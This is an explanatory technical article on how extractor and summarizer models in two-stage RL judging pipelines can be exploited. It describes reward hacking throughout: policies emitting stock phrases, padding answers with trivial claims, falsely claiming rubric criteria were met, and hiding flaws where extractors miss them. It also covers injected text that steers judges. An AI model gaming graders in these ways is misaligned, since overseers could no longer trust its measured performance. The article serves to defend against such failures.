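# Extractor and summarizer models as an attack surface in two-stage judging pipelines

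## What a two-stage judging pipeline is and how its first stage can be exploited

A two-stage judging pipeline grades the output of an AI system with two models in sequence. The first model reads the whole output, which may be a long research report or a record of hundreds of actions on a computer, and condenses it into something shorter, such as a list of claims, a few screenshots or a summary. The second model reads only the shorter version and gives the verdict. Developers use these pipelines to evaluate AI systems and to train them. Errors matter more in training, because the system changes in response to the verdicts and can learn behavior that the pipeline repeatedly rewards by mistake.

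### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each. An update then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or by running tests. Elsewhere, developers use another language model, called the judge, to evaluate the output. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents the judge as a function J(q, a*, o), which takes a question q, a reference answer a* and the policy's output o and returns YES or NO. YES gives a reward of 1 and NO gives a reward of 0. This reward is the only information about the output's quality that the update uses.

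Many experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method in which the policy answers the same prompt several times and the answers compete with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, give its core as follows, leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

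Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i, the advantage, sets how strongly the update pushes toward or away from that answer. An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven of the eight. An undeserved acceptance therefore has the largest effect on hard prompts, where few honest answers succeed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy against seven judges and found that it exploited them only on hard prompts.

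Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Zhao and colleagues encountered it when a policy's answers shrank during training to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The policy had stopped solving problems and produced only stock phrases of the kind that open a solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them. That collapse is easy to spot. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured a less obvious case. Their policy had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, a task in which a program can compute exactly which features of the request mattered. They trained it against a cruder score that did not penalize superfluous reasons. That score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, so the training score alone would have made the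 run look successful. The policy had learned to add superfluous reasons. One explanation from late in training cites eight features when only three determine the decision.

### Why builders restrict what the judge reads

A judge that reads a policy's full response also reads any claims the policy makes about its own work. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with a judge that checked each full response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In one of their baselines, the policy increasingly claimed to have met the criteria while leaving out the content they asked for. At training step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses under an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Judges of agents have a similar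 weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used a fixed set of web tasks, with no training involved, and rewrote only the agent's stated reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Judges then accepted more of the failed runs.

The builder can respond with input restriction, limiting what the judge sees so that the policy has fewer ways to influence it. This is easy when a task ends in a short answer. A program can compare the last boxed expression in a mathematical solution with the reference, ignoring any persuasive text above it. Lyu and colleagues used a program of this kind as their gold check, a more reliable measure of correctness that gives no reward and stays hidden from the policy. It agreed with a blind manual audit on 195 of 200 responses, and in all five disagreements it rejected a correct answer that the policy had failed to box. Gupta and Joshi found the same tendency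 to reject correct answers across the literature. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept on average only 86 to 93% of the right answers.

### When the cutting needs a model

An essay has no boxed final answer for a program to extract. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that no program can precisely verify the facts in a long open-ended answer, and that even strong language models judge them unreliably when they read the answer whole. An agent's trajectory, the full record of its actions, tool outputs, screenshots and stated reasoning, is even harder to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe runs of hundreds of steps in which the only sign of failure may appear in a single screenshot. No fixed rule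 can find the relevant part, because relevance depends on what the task asked for. Builders therefore use a language model, called the first-stage model, to cut the material down before it reaches the judge. The text it passes on is called the handoff, and there are three main types.

A claim extractor breaks an answer into separate statements that a judge can check one at a time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines the extractor as turning a response y into a set of claims C(y), and the response's precision as the fraction of those claims that are true. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A list of those claims scores very well, but it doesn't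 show that the answer hardly dealt with the question.

An evidence selector passes parts of the record to the judge unaltered. WebJudge, one of the graders that Rosset and colleagues compare, rates every screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5 and passes on at most five of them, along with the full list of actions. Suppose an agent buys the right product but adds a warranty that nobody requested. If the selector keeps the product page and the order confirmation but leaves out the warranty page, the judge's screenshots show a successful purchase, and the only evidence of the warranty is a line in the action list.

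A summarizer writes new text about the record. One task in *Gaming the Judge* asks for a hot-spring package in Beppu starting on March 30, and the agent clicks March 31. A summarizer that works from the screenshots can report this mistake, but one that relies on the agent's narration may report the date the agent meant to click. The danger is greater when the summarizer is an untrusted model, one whose operators are not confident that it will report honestly.

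### What training does with the first stage's errors

The first-stage model E takes the policy's output y and produces a handoff h = E(y). The judge J then assigns the reward J(h) = J(E(y)). The judge may also receive the question or a reference answer, but it receives nothing else from the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which, in the simplest case, E extracts a single value from the response and a program compares it with the known target.

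Because the judge sees only the handoff, two outputs that produce the same handoff earn the same reward, whatever else they contain. The whole benefit of this arrangement is that boasts E discards earn nothing, but the same property is also its weakness. Suppose two outputs have the same serious flaw, and E passes it on in one case but loses it in the other. The judge works correctly on what it receives and scores the second output higher. Within a GRPO group, the second output then has the larger advantage, so the update makes outputs like it more likely relative to the first. Training never examines E separately, so it cannot distinguish a reward that came from better work from one that came from an extraction error. Errors of E that lower the score also do damage, because they penalize good work, but training pushes the policy away from outputs that trigger them. Yu and colleagues likewise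 distinguish between grading a fixed set of responses, where faulty scoring only adds noise, and online training, where any systematic fault becomes an incentive.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of the response, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of it, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to put weak claims in footnotes if the extractor always misses them there, but it has no pattern to learn from an extractor that misses one claim in ten at random. The review reports a controlled arithmetic experiment with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. The policy ended up solving 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When an error of this kind produced a reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

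Arunkumar and colleagues tested the extraction step by randomly changing which of the policy's cited reasons the extractor recorded. This weakened the learning signal but did not steer the policy toward a hack. They also replaced their exact extractor with a language model and found no harm over 150 training steps with a 4-billion-parameter policy. A model in the first stage is therefore not always a liability, at least when the task is narrow and the model's mistakes don't change the ranking of outputs.

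The policy does not need to intend any of this. According to Lyu and colleagues, training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy happens to produce it and the judge happens to reward it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. Their patterns were mostly junk, such as a lone bracket or gibberish, and in all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. A flaw in the judge can therefore go unexploited if the policy rarely produces the pattern that triggers it. The original policy produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs in which the researchers had not planted the patterns beforehand showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Selection can work this way on prompts as well as on model weights. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimizer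 wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the scores rose without any rule being broken.

Most of the training experiments described here used short answers or explanations. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found only audits of agentic verification and no training studies. The argument from J(E(y)) therefore relies, for selectors and summarizers, on how the pipeline works and on related experiments. Nobody has measured how quickly a policy would find the gaps in a screenshot selector, for example.

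### Three failures and two sources of hostile text

A handoff can mislead the judge by carrying injected text, meaning text written to steer the model that reads it. A selector that copies passages word for word will copy such text too, and a summarizer may repeat it or act on it. A handoff can also omit a fact that would have lowered the score, as with the warranty page, or misstate what the output contains. Yu and colleagues measured something close to misstatement on a fixed audit set, using responses they constructed to work through a problem without ever giving a final answer. On the criteria that the extractor handled, the false positive rate, the share of bad outputs that the pipeline accepts as good, was 10.5%, even though the extractor had no access to the correct answer. The right value can appear in the working, and an extractor can mistake it for a conclusion that the response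 never drew.

A careful judge may notice injected text because it is present in the handoff. An omission leaves no sign there, and a misstatement usually looks as plausible as a true statement, so someone has to go back to y to find either.

Hostile text can come from the policy, through its answer, its stated reasoning and any files it writes. It can also come from outsiders whose text the agent read, such as a web page owner, an email sender or a contributor to a code repository. Each training update shifts the policy's text toward higher reward, so the text adapts to the particular E and J in use without anyone designing it to. An outsider usually gets no such feedback and has to guess what the pipeline looks like, but can write with a purpose from the start, which may be to make a good run fail or a bad one pass. A restriction aimed at one source can miss the other. For example, deleting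 the agent's reasoning from the handoff does nothing about a web page visible in a screenshot. The sources can also combine. If a page happens to contain words that raise the score, training may favour runs that visit or quote it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a first stage can let more wrong outputs through. A policy produces 100 wrong outputs, each with one flaw that should get it rejected. A judge that reads them in full catches 95% of the flaws and accepts the other 5 outputs. If the same judge instead reads only a first-stage model's summaries, and 80 of the 100 summaries mention the flaw, it still catches 95% of the flaws it sees. It therefore rejects 76 of those 80 outputs and accepts 4. It also accepts the remaining 20, because their summaries contain no flaw to catch. In total, the pipeline accepts 24 wrong outputs instead of 5.

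If the first stage passes on a share p of the flaws and the judge catches a share c of those it receives, the false positive rate is 1 − pc. With p at 80% and c at 95%, the rate is 24%. A perfect judge would lower it only to 20%, while raising p to 95% would lower it to about 10%.

Those figures describe the policy before training. If the 20 lost flaws share a trait, such as perhaps all being in long tables, training will favour outputs with long tables. Once the first stage forwards the flaw in only 40 of 100 wrong outputs, the pipeline accepts 62 of them, although neither stage's model has changed. An audit on the original outputs would still show 24% of wrong outputs being accepted.

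A judge that reads everything may still do worse than the two-stage pipeline. The 95% assumes that reading the policy's own text doesn't change the judge's accuracy, and the rubric experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this assumption is unsafe. With p at 80% and c at 95%, the two-stage pipeline catches 76 flaws in 100, so it does better if a judge reading the full text would catch fewer than that. Whether the full-text judge would catch fewer depends on the policy and can change during the run.

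## Deciding what each stage does and what it may see

A builder can arrange the judging in three ways. The first-stage model can extract a value for ordinary code to compare with the known answer, or it can extract material for a second model to judge. The builder can also skip the first stage and have one judge read everything. Often no single choice suits a whole task. For example, a question about a chart may call for both a number and an explanation, and code can check only the number.

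### Extracting a value and checking it with code

When code gives the verdict, persuasive wording can affect the reward only by changing which value the extractor reports. The comparison takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same inputs.

The main drawback of rules is that they tend to reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which compared rule-based and model-based checkers in reinforcement learning on mathematics, found that this happened especially when the policy was strong. Model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed test sets but easier to exploit in training. Gupta and Joshi, summarizing a similar comparison, report that the policy trained with a rule finished at a lower level of performance, while under a fine-tuned generative judge the reward stopped tracking true correctness at around step 450. Lower performance is the more tolerable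 problem, because a higher reward still means better work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* accordingly recommends rules wherever they rarely accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and a hybrid of rules and a model elsewhere.

A language model in front of the code can recover some of the lost answers, because it can find an answer anywhere in the response. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten language models and found that this step can greatly affect scores. On one benchmark, the same outputs from one model scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

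The builder must also decide what happens when the extractor finds no answer. On one task in the same audit, the scoring code could read only two of a model's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark left the unreadable answers out of the denominator and reported 100%, whereas counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. In training, a similar rule would let a policy avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by making it unreadable.

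Code can have exploitable bugs too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls the dangerous case a silent false positive, in which the checker accepts an incorrect answer and nothing signals the mistake. The policy can find such a bug without access to the source code, by producing an answer that triggers it. Testing the checker against a stricter one helps, but a clean result covers only the cases tested.

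### Leaving the verdict to a model

Many criteria can't be reduced to a single value. If a response must explain why a bridge failed, a judge has to decide whether its wording means the same as the reference explanation. The builder can still put an extractor before the judge. In *ScalableRAG* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, the first call receives the question and a possibly long answer. It returns only the final answer, or a fixed label if it can't determine one. The second call receives that string without the policy's reasoning, compares it with the correct answer, and may give partial credit. The evaluators also run exact matching on the same string, so they can compare a judge's score with a mechanical one.

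A short handoff can still be exploited if it contains free text. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has a verifier that uses a language model for some of its checks. When its developers used the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning on search tasks, where a successful run needs only one action that changes anything, the agent learned to fill its actions with strings of increasingly complex code. The strings overwhelmed the verifier's language model, which accepted bad runs. Adding a general check on style stopped the behavior in follow-up experiments. Other kinds of handoff can cause different problems. For example, the length of a list of claims can affect the reward.

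A single judge that reads everything avoids losing facts between stages, but it also reads every boast and piece of injected text. The experiments with rubrics and with agents' stated reasoning in the previous section showed that judges can give credit for such claims. Some judges can use tools to look for evidence themselves, so they depend less on the policy's account.

The number of calls doesn't predict cost well. In all three arrangements, some model has to read the long output once, unless a simple rule can find the answer. An extractor therefore saves money only if it is cheaper than the judge that would otherwise do the reading, or if several later checks can reuse its handoff. Using a cheaper model to give the verdict can also make training less effective. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier stalled at a best reward of 0.704, compared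 with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges substantially reduced exploitation but didn't end it. The study trained policies against rubric judges, then checked the results with a panel of three frontier models from different families. When the rubric left out important faults, judges using it preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. An extractor that looks only for what the rubric names has the same limit.

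### Choosing a route for each criterion

Yu and colleagues make the choice separately for each criterion. Their system trains models that answer questions about images. Several frontier models draft criteria for each question, and another step merges the drafts into one checklist. Every criterion has a description d, a weight, a label marking it as essential or additional, a reference z and a verifier tag V. The tag identifies the code that can check the criterion, or is empty if no code can.

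If there is a tag, the first-stage model receives the text of the question x, the response y, the description and the tag. It returns a value, and the code compares that value with the target:

â = E(x, y, d, V), then s = V(â, z)

Here â is the extracted value and s is the score. The available code compares text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, points and boxes drawn on an image. If the tag is empty, a judge reads the question, the response, the description and a written reference, and returns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1:

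s = J(x, y, d, z)

In the researchers' test set, 1,910 of 3,148 criteria, about 61%, took the route through code.

Yu and colleagues withhold the target from the extractor and the image from both the extractor and the judge. They call this minimal exposure. The judge gets the reference because it needs something to compare the response with.

Code should check a value taken from the response, never a judgment made by the extractor. Suppose a criterion requires the response to say that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. A builder could have the extractor return "true" if the response gets this right, then have code compare that output with the expected value, "true". The extractor would be making the whole decision and the code would add nothing, even though the check looks deterministic. Hiding the expected value wouldn't help either, because it is easy to guess.

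To enforce the rule, Yu and colleagues let the models that draft a checklist use only the verifiers suited to the task. The extractor must return an empty value when it finds no answer, and the code scores that value as zero. It must also pass badly formatted coordinates unchanged to the code for handling, so that it doesn't repair the policy's mistakes. Some defenses against injected text also use fixed output formats like these.

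Failing any essential criterion reduces the content score to zero, so a policy can't make up for a missing answer by earning credit on additional criteria. An undeserved pass on an essential criterion therefore benefits the policy more than one on an additional criterion.

An off-the-shelf model chose the correct route and verifier for only 82.0% of criteria and handled only 71.7% correctly overall. Reinforcement learning on labels chosen by a vote among several frontier models raised these figures to 100% and 95.0%. Even then, the trained model scored every criterion correctly on only 87.3% of responses, so about one response in eight received at least one wrong score.

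The researchers then trained a policy with the complete system and compared it with one trained by ordinary checking of the final answer. On three sets of training data, the complete system raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains reflect the detailed rubrics and the scoring rules as well as the restricted inputs, so they do not measure the effect of withholding the target alone.

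In this system, both routes can contribute to the score of a single response. A builder who instead sends some prompts to code and others to a judge may get a different balance from the one planned. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased branch of a model for English and Indian languages in which a judge scored 70% of the prompts and pass-or-fail checks scored the other 30%. The policy answered each prompt 16 times. If it solves a problem with probability p, all 16 answers receive the same score with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 44% when p is 0.95. A group with identical scores provides no training signal for a relative method such as GRPO, so the system discarded such groups, which made up 35 to 49% of those scored by pass-or-fail checks. The judge had to rank the answers, so all of its groups survived, and the ratio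 of judge-scored to check-scored groups became roughly 80:20 instead of the planned 70:30.

### An audit of what the restrictions achieve

To isolate the effect of each restriction, Yu and colleagues ran their trained grader on a fixed set of 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal responses. They used a language model to rewrite normal responses into three kinds of failure: responses without a final answer, fluent responses on the wrong subject, and plausible responses with a wrong answer. For a fourth, adversarial kind, they first searched for ways to obtain undeserved credit and found three: describing the answer in authoritative jargon without stating it, claiming that elaborate mathematics reduces to the answer, and reasoning soundly before choosing the wrong option. Each kind had 250 responses, and two other models checked that every response showed the intended fault.

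The first column of figures gives the grader's accuracy on normal responses, and the others give its false positive rate on each kind of abnormal response.

| Setting | Normal: accuracy | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default restrictions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
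| Everything exposed | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code verifier | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on normal responses hardly changes between settings and is highest without the code. A builder who tested only normal responses would have no reason to keep any of the restrictions. The settings differ more when a response lacks an answer or is written to disguise a wrong one. Exposing everything raises the adversarial rate from 18.0% to 22.4%, and removing the code raises it to 21.2%. Showing the image has little effect on adversarial responses but raises the rate for missing answers from 11.5% to 14.1%.

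Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are modest, and each is based on only 250 constructed responses. The audit can't show how much the gaps would matter in training, because no policy was adapting to the grader.

An 18% false positive rate is also high for the best of the four settings. In that setting, the rate was 21.4% on criteria that went through the extractor and code, and 13.7% on those that went to the judge. The 21.4% rate means that a deterministic comparison offers limited protection when a model chooses the value to compare. It doesn't follow that the judge would have been safer for those criteria, because the two groups contain different criteria.

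### Why an extractor supplies a missing answer

An extractor has to fill a field even when the response contains nothing to put there. If its prompt includes the target, it can easily produce a well-formed result by copying the target. The code then compares the target with itself and awards full credit. Yu and colleagues suggest that this shortcut explains the higher rates when the extractor sees everything. They suggest that the image may have a similar effect, because a model may be able to work out the answer from it.

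When the extractor supplies values for answerless responses, the resulting false positive rate is f × s, where f is the share of answerless responses that get a value and s is the share of those values that match the target. If the extractor can see the target, s can approach 1. Withholding the target limits s to how often the extractor can work out the answer from the question and the response. In a hypothetical case where f is 20% and the extractor works out half the answers, withholding the target can cut the rate from about 20% to 10%.

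Withholding the image lowers s further on questions that need it. Neither measure brings f to zero, which may partly explain why so many adversarial responses still succeed. The formula also implies that a more capable extractor can benefit less from a hidden target, because it can solve more of the questions itself, so it also has to be better at leaving the field empty. Code can flag an extracted value that appears nowhere in the response, but this check misses a value that the response mentions in passing but doesn't give as its answer.

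A judge can make the same mistake without extracting anything. One example in the audit asks which part of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response describes the vessel at length but never names it. The extractor returned an empty value, so the code gave no credit. The judge gave full credit, explaining that the description matched a boiler even though the response hadn't used the word. This may seem generous to a human reader, but a policy trained with this grader wouldn't need to learn the word to get full credit.

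Training can make this weakness much worse. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes GRPO runs in which the reward came from a generative verifier, a model that writes an explanation before its verdict. When a response was cut short or had no answer, the verifier sometimes wrote answer-like content in its own explanation and then approved the response. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 outputs in each were false positives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that discriminative verifiers, which classify an answer without writing an explanation, were considerably more robust on fixed tests and in training.

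### Extracting and judging in one call

A single call can extract the answer and grade it at the same time. It takes the question q, the response y and the correct answer a*, and returns both the extracted answer and the verdict v:

(â, v) = M(q, y, a*)

Two calls separate the steps:

â = E(q, y), then v = J(q, â, a*)

When a single call both extracts and grades the answer, the extracted answer can depend on the correct one. Using two calls prevents this, although the extractor may still solve the question itself. The second call less than doubles the expense because it reads a short answer instead of the whole response.

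Berriche and colleagues first reproduced each benchmark's own scoring, then judged all eight benchmarks with one standardized procedure that used the single call. GPT-5.4 was the judge. Its prompt included the correct answer and instructions to extract the model's answer word for word, ignore options mentioned only in passing, and not correct or infer anything. In one case, a model named the correct category of software weakness early on, then contradicted itself repeatedly and never settled on an answer. The judge recorded that there was no answer and marked the response wrong. Seeing the correct answer therefore doesn't always lead a strong model to supply one that the response lacks.

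The single call also did well in wider checks. People agreed with all 80 decisions in a random sample. Two annotators examined 120 cases from the hardest groups, where the judge had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple pattern-matching rule. The judge was right in 113 (94.2%). In some of the seven errors, it credited an answer the model had never committed to, and in others it missed an answer the model had given. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a second judge, agreed with 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts.

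Agreement between two judges would also be high if both tended to read the known answer into vague responses, so the human checks are stronger evidence. About 85% of the calls concerned multiple-choice questions, where the judge almost always found an answer to extract, compared with 97.87% of the time on open-ended questions. The models under evaluation had not trained against this judge, so they had no chance to adapt to its mistakes. The audit compared the single call with people, pattern matching and a second judge, but not with separate calls, so its figures don't show how much accuracy separate calls would add or lose.

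For a fixed test with short answers, this is good evidence that one careful call is enough. In training, the results from Yu and colleagues support keeping the target out of the extraction step. Separate calls can do this, but their own system uses a single prompt that omits the targets of code-checked criteria, and the model returns one structured result for the entire checklist. The prompt still shows written references for the other criteria, so anyone copying this design should check that none of them reveals a hidden target.

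### What happens to text the judge never reads

Restricting the judge's input also has drawbacks. Useful reasoning in the hidden part of a response earns credit only if it improves the visible answer, and the judge can't detect when that reasoning becomes longer, shorter or worse.

Raj and colleagues trained the unreleased branch against a judge that compared pairs of answers with the reasoning removed. They report that the length of the reasoning drifted because the judge never received it. They tried to control the drift with a bonus for the shortest reasoning, and the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

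The bonus explains much of this collapse, because it directly rewarded the policy for writing less, and a policy can always shorten its reasoning easily. The restriction also contributed, since a judge that saw only final answers could not penalize missing reasoning. All the published figures come from runs with some reward or penalty for length, so they don't show how far the reasoning would have drifted without one. Showing the reasoning to the judge might not have helped either, because the policy might have learned to fill it with whatever the judge scored highly.

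A second design penalized the policy for going over or under a target length. Reasoning still became 60% shorter, and the model lost more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark. Raj and colleagues finally adopted a penalty that applies only above a generous limit, so the policy gains nothing by shortening reasoning that is already below it.

Restricting the judge's input doesn't explain every side effect in these experiments. After training against the judge, the model also lost 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short answer from a passage, because it now wrapped the answer in a full sentence. The judge's input included that extra text. A builder who hides part of the output from the judge needs a separate test whose result depends on the hidden part, as the AIME result did, and also needs tests of the visible output.

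## Extracting claims from an open-ended answer

A biography or a research report can contain dozens of facts, so the extractor must return a list of claims instead of a single value. The policy's answer determines how many claims the list contains and how likely each one is to be false, and the policy can raise its score by changing either.

### From an answer to a score

Most claim-based graders start by splitting an answer into separate claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this step with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." An extractor can split it into four claims: Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. If the sentence began with "he", the extractor would also have to replace the pronoun with Babbage's name, because a judge that receives a claim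 on its own can't tell whom "he" refers to.

Next, the extractor drops statements that no evidence could settle, such as opinions and advice. A search retrieves passages about each remaining claim, and the judge decides whether they support it. A program then counts the claims (T) and those that the evidence supports (S). Precision is P = S/T. The evidence supports the claims that Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic, so S is 2, T is 4 and precision is 50%.

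Much of the research grades answers with FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) or VeriScore (2024). *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains how the three differ.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One sentence at a time | Same prompt as FActScore | Takes neighbouring sentences into account |
| Making claims stand alone | No separate step | A separate step rewrites vague references | Part of the extraction |
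| Filtering | None | Removes claims it considers irrelevant | Extracts only claims that evidence can verify |
| Evidence | Usually Wikipedia | Web search | Web search |
| Usual score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

The VeriScore paper argued that SAFE's relevance check also removed many valid claims. VeriScore has no such check, so a supported claim counts in the answer's favor even if it is irrelevant to the question.

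An answer containing only one safe fact gets a perfect precision score. F1@K addresses this weakness by taking the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall, R = min(1, S/K), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number of correct claims the grader expects. If 8 of 10 claims are supported and K is 20, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.40 and F1@20 is 0.53.

The choice of evidence also affects precision, because a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for models that gave long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Pipelines also need a scoring rule for answers with no claims. These answers usually get a precision of zero, but leaving them out of the average raised one model's precision from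 10.1% to 78.1%.

### How the split changes the score

The Babbage sentence can get almost any score, depending on how the extractor splits it. An extractor that returns only "Babbage was a mathematician" gives it 100%. One that returns "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" gives it 0%, because each claim contains something false. An extractor can also add a claim that isn't in the sentence. If it adds that Babbage was an engineer, which is true, the answer gets credit for a fact that the extractor supplied.

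Wanner and colleagues applied several splitting methods to the same set of biographies, written by 12 language models about 500 people, and obtained different FActScores. They also counted how many of the extracted claims the original sentences contained. The average per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, depending on the method.

Some of this variation is random. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. A policy can't learn to exploit random variation, but it can exploit an extractor that splits claims differently depending on sentence structure. Suppose an extractor tends to keep the contents of a long clause together as one claim. A policy with eight true facts and two false ones could write each true fact as a short sentence and put both false ones in a single long clause. The extractor would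 then return nine claims, eight of them true, and precision would rise from 80% to 89% with the same facts.

### Repeated, trivial and empty statements

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found ways to raise these scores without adding useful information. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write biographies full of trivially true statements, and then did the same with repetitive biographies. They trained on examples of each style rather than using reinforcement learning. The model's normal biographies scored 54.0% on FActScore, the trivial ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%.

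The much weaker GPT-2 reached 82.2% with trivial statements but only 35.4% with repetition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repetition works only if the model can produce at least one correct fact to repeat. Trivial statements require almost no knowledge, since "this is a person" is true of anyone with an encyclopedia entry.

These problems persist in newer graders. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore counted near-identical claims about the same person separately and credited bare song titles as supported claims, although a title alone is not a claim.

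Some judges also give credit for text with no factual content. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended short neutral phrases to fixed summaries and scored the results against the source documents. Scores from several specialized models rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as for correcting a real error. These models compare a summary with a document without using a language model to extract claims, so the result applies to the checking step. An extractor might drop such phrases before they reach the judge, but the song titles suggest that a builder should test this.

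A general-purpose language model prompted to score the summaries directly barely reacted to the phrases, but it tended to rely on its own knowledge. When the source contradicted what the model had probably learned, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

### A reward built from claim counts

A true claim can be specific, new and well supported, and still have nothing to do with the question. This is the hardest kind of padding for a claim-based reward to handle. Chen and colleagues, whose model answered a question about an immigration attorney with facts about immigration law, designed a reward with this problem in mind. A response that doesn't follow the required format gets −1. Any other response gets

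R = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms.

An answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision term of 8/11, or 0.73. If the policy adds 20 true but irrelevant claims, the term rises to 28/31, or 0.90, even though the two false claims remain and the reader now has to find the relevant facts among the padding. F1@20 would rise even more, from 0.53 to 0.97, because the padding improves both precision and recall.

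The formula also determines which claims are worth adding. If a new claim has probability p of being supported, the expected change in the precision term is

[p(T + 1) − S] / [(T + 1)(T + 2)]

This is positive whenever p exceeds S/(1 + T), the term's current value. In the example, any claim with more than a 73% chance of support raises the expected reward. The threshold rises with the term, and the policy gains most from the safest statements it can produce. General facts about a profession or a country are often safer than details about an obscure person.

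The detail term, λ log(1 + S), was meant to stop the policy from earning high precision with a very short answer. But it counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant, so it adds to the incentive to pad. With λ at 0.1, the 20 extra claims add another 0.12 through this term.

The relevance term, μW, was meant to stop the policy from filling its answers with facts about something else. In the main experiment, μ is 0.1, so irrelevance can lower the reward by at most 0.1. The 20 claims in the example gain 0.18 on the precision term alone, and seven would outweigh the loss. If the answer was going to lose the comparison with the reference anyway, the padding doesn't lower its reward at all.

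Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of reward terms. The averages below cover six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
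| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All terms, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All terms, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

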